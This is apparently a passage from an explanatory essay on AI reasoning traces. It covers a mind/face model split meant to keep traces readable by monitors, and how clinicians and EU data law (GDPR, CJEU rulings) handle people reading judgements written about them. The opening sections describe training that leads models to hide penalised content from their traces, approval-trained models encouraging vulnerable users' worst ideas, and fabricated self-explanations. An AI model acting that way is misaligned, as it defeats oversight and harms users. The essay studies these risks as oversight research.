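For the resignation letter, the mind would write down its guesses about the user's mood and motives and conclude that a short, neutral letter is best, and the face would write it. If the user gave the letter a thumbs-down for being curt, the company would train only the face on that rating. A monitor could still read the mind's original trace.

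Using separate models to write the trace and the answer goes further than adding a summariser to a model like o1. A summariser changes what users see of the trace, but the same model still writes both the trace and the answer, so training on answers can still affect the trace. A company using two models could also add a summariser if it wanted to show users some of the reasoning.

The research note tested a simplified version on the detector puzzle, training both models at once with reinforcement learning. The split sometimes kept the word "detector" in the trace, but results varied a lot between runs, and the note describes them only as some positive evidence.

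Using separate weights for the model that writes the reasoning trace (the "mind") and the model that writes the reply (the "face") blocks only one of the two routes for spillover. If the trace contains a penalized word, the face may repeat it and lose reward. If the mind's reward depends on the face's score, the mind still learns to avoid the word. To prevent this, a company would need to reward the mind only for getting the task right and keep any score for tact or wording out of its training. That is harder when tact is part of the task, as in a conversation about grief.

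The split also costs more to run, because the company has to keep two models in memory and the face has to process everything written so far before it can begin its answer. The researchers put the upper limit at twice the usual computing. Their training runs on the file-checking puzzle took 30% longer, with two models of the same size and no effort to save time. A smaller face would cost less. Companies that summarise their traces already pay for a second model to read them, so the added expense might not be large.

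A more serious objection is that the pressure to please users moves to the face. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated approval learned to encourage vulnerable users' worst ideas. A face trained on approval could learn the same thing, and if it answers without reasoning first, it would leave no reasoning trace for a monitor to read.

A monitor could, however, compare the face's answer with the mind's conclusion. If the mind concludes that a program fails on an empty list and the face praises the program, the monitor can detect the contradiction. A slight change in the warmth of a letter would be much harder to catch.

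The company also has to decide how much of the trace the face should read. If the face reads all of it, the suspicion of spite might make the letter colder. If it receives only the conclusion, such as "neutral letter, suggest rereading it in the morning", the suspicion can affect the letter only through an instruction that a monitor can check. But the face would then have less information about the user, and might leave out sympathy that someone awake at 3 a.m. would have welcomed.

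## Medical notes and European data law, where people may read what is written about them

Doctors and therapists also write down judgements about their patients. For a long time they wrote mainly for themselves and their colleagues, but in a growing number of countries patients can read the notes online, a practice called open notes. According to *Preparing Patients and Clinicians for Open Notes in Mental Health*, US rules have required nearly all health providers to offer it since April 2021. Researchers have measured how patients react to the notes and how clinicians change what they write, and their findings are the best available guide to what might happen if users could read a model's guesses about them. People in the European Union also have a legal right to see data about themselves, and that right may cover guesses in a reasoning trace.

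### What offended patients

*Words Matter* (Fernández, Fossa and colleagues, 2021) analysed a 2017 survey of patients at three American health systems. Of the 22,959 people who had read at least one note and answered the relevant questions, 2,411 (10.5%) had felt judged or offended by something they read. The survey asked whether this had ever happened, so the rate per note must be lower. The share of patients who had felt this way was 6.2% among those who had read one note and 13.0% among those who had read four or more. Only about a fifth of invited patients took part.

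About a third of the explanations concerned errors and surprises, such as an examination that the patient said had never happened, or a diagnosis of depression that the doctor hadn't mentioned. Another third concerned labels. Patients disliked "obese", "elderly" and "anxious", and some even objected to "pleasant" because it meant the doctor was judging their personality. The rest were mostly about disrespect. One patient was annoyed to read that they had "denied" numbness: "I did not deny these things. I said I didn't feel them."

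Some patients took offence at text that contained no judgement. Several read the standard diagnosis "Dizziness and Giddiness" as mockery, and one thought "pseudo-claudication", a nerve condition, meant that the doctor suspected them of faking. Others saw impatience in a stock sentence that doctors include for billing, about the length of the appointment. Users who found the word "psychosis" in Claude's thinking could easily have made the same mistake and taken Anthropic's stock instructions for a judgement of them.

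Patients in fair or poor health were about twice as likely to have felt judged or offended as those in better health (17.6% vs. 9.0%). *Understanding Patient-Reported Offenses in Electronic Health Records* (Simola, Kujala and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap among 4,590 users of Finland's national patient portal. Of those who had received mental health care, 25.4% had felt offended, compared with 11.6% of patients treated for conditions other than mental illness or cancer. Fewer than one in 200 of the portal's users answered the survey, so the true rates could be quite different.

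Among the offended patients who gave a reason, those with experience of mental health care were twice as likely as the others to object to a professional's opinion or conclusion. One complained that a doctor had considered them "mentally unstable due to my respiratory symptoms". A patient from another group said their doctor had avoided calling them overweight in person but then wrote it in the notes, and they would have preferred to hear it aloud. That preference supports having a chatbot state a serious concern in its answer rather than leave the user to discover it in the trace.

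Most patients liked having access. *OpenNotes After 7 Years* (Walker, Leveille and colleagues, 2019), which used the same American survey, found that 73% of note readers rated the notes as very important for taking care of their health, and 70% for feeling in control of their care. Only 3% had been very confused by the notes and 5% more worried, and 98% thought online access was a good idea. According to *Patients, clinicians and open notes*, about one in five note readers in a large American survey had found an error, and 40% of those considered it serious.

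If users reacted to reasoning traces as patients react to their medical notes, most would want access and a minority would be hurt by it. Ill or distressed users would be hurt more often, and a model has more reason to guess at users' state of mind when they seem distressed.

### What clinicians stopped writing

*Changes in Documentation After Implementing Open Notes in Mental Health Care* (Meier-Diedrich, Blease and colleagues, 2025) compared notes from three psychiatric outpatient clinics in Germany, 453 written before the clinics introduced open notes and 423 written after. Raters scored each note from 1 to 3 on 16 features of its language. The average score for demeaning language fell from 1.60 to 1.21, and for stigmatising language from 1.32 to 1.10. The notes also became easier to understand and more often acknowledged uncertainty or another point of view.

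The ten clinicians interviewed mostly said the content of their notes had stayed the same, but some described omissions. Five included a hypothesis only if they had already discussed it with the patient. Three deliberately left out things such as their own emotional reactions to a patient or worries about suicide. One psychologist said of signs that a crisis might be coming, "I'd omit those kinds of concerns."

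The clinicians also kept writing ordinary notes in the clinics' internal system. They could copy a note to the patient portal unchanged or rewrite it for the patient, much as a summariser rewrites a trace. The study took its later notes from the portal, so it shows how clinicians write for patients but not whether the internal notes became less frank. It also excluded patients who were suicidal or psychotic, for whom frankness might matter most.

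A broader review suggests that clinicians do become less candid when patients can read their notes. *Impact of Patient Online Record Access on Documentation* (Meier-Diedrich, Lyckblad and colleagues, 2025) covered 42 studies from several countries and branches of medicine. Between 15% and 52% of clinicians, depending on the study, said they had become less candid. Many left out tentative diagnoses and "gut feelings" that could have helped the next clinician. Some kept "shadow records", private notes that patients could not see. But only eight of the studies examined actual notes, and they found small to moderate changes in content. In two studies, fewer clinicians reported becoming less candid than had expected to.

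Family doctors in England have described how such omissions could harm patient care. In *Patient Online Record Access in English Primary Care*, one reports writing "only facts and observations" and leaving out thoughts that would normally help the next doctor. A clinician quoted in *Primary care staff’s views and experience of patients’ online access* fears that care will become less safe without notes like "query cancer", because the next person might not think of cancer.

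The next doctor to read a patient's notes is in much the same position as a monitor reading a model's reasoning, since both depend on someone else's candid suspicions. The review cites the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who argues that transparency leads people to write what is fit for the public and conceal their real reasons. The German notes suggest that she is only partly right, because their tone improved but the writers also expressed more uncertainty. Tone and substance can evidently change separately in people, as they may in models. But several clinicians also left out substance out of kindness, though they faced no penalty for being frank.

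### The exception for psychotherapy notes

Under the HIPAA Privacy Rule, the main US regulation on medical privacy, patients have no right of access to "psychotherapy notes". The term covers only a mental health professional's notes that record or analyse a counselling conversation and are kept separate from the rest of the medical record. The open-notes rules of 2021 also exclude these notes, but a therapist may choose to show them to the patient.

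The definition of the private file excludes prescriptions, session times, test results and any summary of the patient's diagnosis, symptoms, treatment plan, prognosis or progress. A therapist can therefore withhold a passing hunch about why someone wants to leave their job, but the patient can ask to see the diagnosis that determines their treatment.

An AI company could adopt a similar rule by keeping the raw trace for monitors and letting users read any conclusion that affects them. In the resignation example, the suspicion about the manager could stay private as long as it changed nothing. If it led the model to leave out the usual thanks, the model would have to say so or ask.

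The therapist's file has another protection that a hidden trace usually lacks. Nobody but the therapist may see it without the patient's written permission, except in a few cases such as supervised training, legal defence and some official oversight. When a company hides a trace from the user, its own staff and software may still read it. To justify this secrecy by comparing itself to a therapist, the company would also have to limit who reads the trace and for what purpose.

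Clinicians in the US veterans' health system have no way to keep selected progress notes from patients, according to *A Qualitative Analysis of How Online Access to Mental Health Notes*. *Open notes in psychotherapy* reports that about half of the mental health clinicians surveyed there would be "pleased" if open notes ended. Opinion is more favourable across American medicine as a whole, with 74% of clinicians in *The Views and Experiences of Clinicians Sharing Medical Record Notes With Patients* calling sharing notes a good idea.

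### How a trace differs from a clinician's note

A clinician signs a note and is accountable for it. Colleagues may act on it years later, and a patient can complain to a regulator or sue. A doctor who writes "anxious" is trained, has met the patient and thought the judgement worth recording. Nobody vouches for a sentence in a reasoning trace. The model may write "they may be upset" and reject the idea two lines later, or guess something quite different if it answers the same message again.

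A guess in a trace therefore deserves less weight than a doctor's note, and users who understood this might be less hurt by the guess. But some readers of Gemini's traces took them for its real opinion, so it would be unwise to assume that users will understand the difference.

Patients can also ask the clinician what a remark meant. A user can question the model without waiting for an appointment, but the experiment by Hao and colleagues suggests that the model's explanation may be fabricated.

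The comparison is weakest for what the writer leaves out. A doctor who no longer writes "query cancer" still knows about the suspicion, can phone a colleague and can tell a researcher what is missing. If training has taught a model to leave out a suspicion, a monitor can't rely on the model to report it. Open notes are therefore a better guide to how users would react than to how a model would change under pressure. They may also understate the damage to monitoring, because clinicians can pass on what they don't write down.

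### Whether a guess counts as personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A chatbot company usually has an email address or phone number for each account, so it can connect a stored trace to its user. It is less obvious whether a guess in the trace "relates to" that user. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has ruled on two comparable kinds of text and reached a different result for each.

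The first ruling, the CJEU's *YS v Minister voor Immigratie, Integratie en Asiel* (2014), concerned applicants for Dutch residence permits who wanted to see the "minute", an internal document in which a case officer explains the reasons for a draft decision (Panopticon, *Personal Data in the CJEU*). The Court held that facts such as the applicant's name, nationality and date of birth were personal data, but that the legal analysis containing them was not. It reasoned that an applicant can't check a legal analysis for accuracy as they can a date of birth, and that the right of access exists to protect privacy, not to open government files.

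Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, asked for his marked script after failing an exam. In *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the CJEU held that his answers and any comments by the examiner were his personal data. Personal data includes "opinions and assessments" linked to a person by their content, purpose or effect. An examiner's comments were linked to Nowak in all three ways, because they assessed his knowledge, were written to record that assessment and could affect his career. The Court distinguished the Dutch case because a candidate might need to check the comments for accuracy or ask for their deletion.

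Both rulings interpreted the directive that the GDPR replaced, but the definition of personal data has hardly changed. Under that definition, "They might be resigning to punish their manager" looks more like an examiner's comment than a legal analysis. It is an opinion about the user's motives, and the user is best placed to say whether it is true. It may also affect the letter they receive. The purpose test is harder to meet because the model was writing a letter, not assessing anyone, but the Court accepts a link to the person through any one of content, purpose or effect.

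Other parts of the same trace may not be personal data. If the model considers whether company policy lets it help with resignation letters, that passage resembles the case officer's legal analysis. A company could argue that the whole trace resembles that analysis, because the model writes it to prepare for a decision. The argument is weaker for guesses about the user, since users can check those against the facts of their own lives. No court or data protection regulator appears to have decided the matter for reasoning traces.

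### Guesses about health and other sensitive subjects

The GDPR generally forbids processing data about a person's health, sexual orientation, religion or political opinions unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. A model can infer such things from messages that never mention them. In case C-184/20 (2022), the Court of Justice of the EU considered a Lithuanian law under which an ethics commission published officials' declarations of interests online, including their partners' names. The declarations didn't state anyone's sexual orientation, but readers could often deduce it from the partner's name. The Court held that this was enough to make the information sensitive data.

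On this reasoning, "The user may be losing touch with reality" is probably health data even if the user has never mentioned an illness. A wrong guess may also count, because in a 2023 case about Meta's data collection, the Court said the prohibition applies whether or not the information is correct and whether or not the company was looking for it.

A company could reply that the Lithuanian case was very different, because a partner's name allows a fairly confident deduction and the commission made the name public. A sentence such as "It's 3 a.m. for them, so they may be upset or unable to sleep" is tentative, and if the trace is hidden, perhaps nobody will read it. If every such sentence were health data, a chatbot might need explicit consent before it could consider why someone was awake. The Court may eventually distinguish between inferences based on how likely they are to be correct,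 or on what the company does with them. Until then, the safest legal position for a company is to ask for consent before it deliberately checks users for signs of mental illness, or to keep no record of the check, although that would also remove the evidence a monitor needs.

### Asking to see a hidden trace

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people obtain a copy of their personal data, normally within a month. It applies only to data the company still has, so a user who asks for a deleted trace will get nothing. The GDPR also requires companies to keep data in identifiable form no longer than they need it. In Nowak's case, the CJEU suggested that an exam script loses its purpose once nobody can challenge the result. A company could therefore delete traces as soon as the model has replied, which would protect users' privacy and spare the company from access requests. But investigators could not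 then find out why the model had encouraged a vulnerable user to resign.

If the company still has the trace, the user probably isn't entitled to all of it. EU Law Radar explains that in the Dutch case, the Court accepted a full summary of the applicant's data instead of the document itself. An Irish appeal court later took a similar view in Nowak's own dispute, and BDK Advokati's *Nowak* sums up that view as access to data, not documents. But in a 2023 case about an Austrian credit agency, the CJEU ruled that a copy must be a faithful and intelligible reproduction of the data. A word-for-word list of the trace's sentences about the user would probably meet that standard, while a thought summary that turned the suspicion of spite into "Considering the user's reasons for leaving" would be unlikely to.

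Companies would also object that traces are trade secrets. Under Article 15(4), a copy must not harm the rights and freedoms of others. The GDPR's preamble lists trade secrets as an example, but adds that this should not lead a company to withhold all information. In February 2025, the CJEU ruled in the case of a woman in Austria who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that a company relying on trade secrets must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

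The trade-secret objection is strong for a whole trace but much weaker for a sentence like "This user is easily swayed", which would teach a rival almost nothing about how to reason. Giving users only such sentences seems a reasonable compromise. A company would have to find them, perhaps with another model, and might miss some. It would also have to guard against rivals who made requests in bulk.

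It may also be unclear whom a user should ask for the reasoning. If someone uses a resignation-letter app built on Claude, the app's developer may hold an encrypted block of reasoning that only Anthropic can decrypt. The developer would normally answer the user's request, but it can't read the text, and Anthropic may not have kept a copy. Nobody seems to have ruled on this arrangement either.

Encrypting reasoning traces hides them from users, but the traces can still expose personal data. *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces* (Schneier, 2026) reports on research showing that encrypted traces in public logs could be recovered and contained such data.

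With a right of access, unlike a thinking panel, users would see the model's guesses about them only if they asked, so someone who just wanted a letter wouldn't come across an accusation by accident. In the study by Monteiro and colleagues, people were least comfortable with intrusive inferences that surprised them, and someone who files a request at least expects to find something. But the answer could arrive a month later, too late to improve a letter the user has already sent.

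### Correcting a guess

The GDPR also lets people have inaccurate data corrected. Suppose the user in the resignation example obtains the trace and wants the company to replace the suspicion of spite with their real reason for leaving, which is to care for their father. The CJEU held in Nowak's case that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data. A candidate can't correct wrong answers after an exam, because the errors show how much the candidate knew. The candidate can object, however, if someone has mixed up the scripts or if the comments don't accurately record the examiner's evaluation.

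If a company keeps traces to monitor its model, a false guess is likewise an accurate record of what the model wrote. Rewriting it would destroy evidence that the model had misjudged someone. The GDPR offers a better solution by letting people add a statement to incomplete data. Users could put their own account of what was true beside the guess, which would give a monitor information it rarely has.

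The user would have a much stronger case for correcting the guess if the company used it to decide how to treat them later, because the purpose of the data would then be to describe the user. For example, a chatbot might store "tends to act out of spite" in its memory, or a safety system might add a suspicion of bad intent to an account's risk score.

A summary of a trace can also misstate the model's guess, for example by changing "may be upset" to "is upset". By analogy with the examiner's comments in the exam case, the user could ask the company to correct the summary even if the company left the raw trace unchanged. Nobody appears to have tested this argument in court.

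Medical practice suggests that people would use such a right sensibly. According to *Patients, clinicians and open notes*, most patients who contacted their doctor about an error were satisfied with the outcome. But a doctor can recall the appointment and decide whether the patient is right. An AI company would often have only the user's word as evidence of the user's motives.

### Changes under negotiation in 2026

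The EU is revising the GDPR through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The European Commission had proposed narrowing the definition of personal data so that it depended more on whether the company holding the information can identify the person. That could have helped an app developer argue that an encrypted trace was not personal data in its hands. National governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, they want to keep the existing definition and clarify the rules on pseudonymised data, in which a code or similar substitute replaces a person's name. The final text still depends on negotiations with the European Parliament.

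Two other proposals in the Commission's package could matter more for traces. One would create new grounds for processing sensitive data when developing and operating AI systems, which might cover some guesses about users' health. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, reports that the EU's data protection regulators want the scope of these grounds clarified. The other would let companies refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person was abusing their rights for purposes other than protecting their data. This could stop a rival from collecting traces through mass requests, but it could also give a company an excuse to refuse a user who wants to know why a chatbot treated them coldly. The regulators want the rule to depend on whether the person intended abuse, which would make that excuse harder to use.
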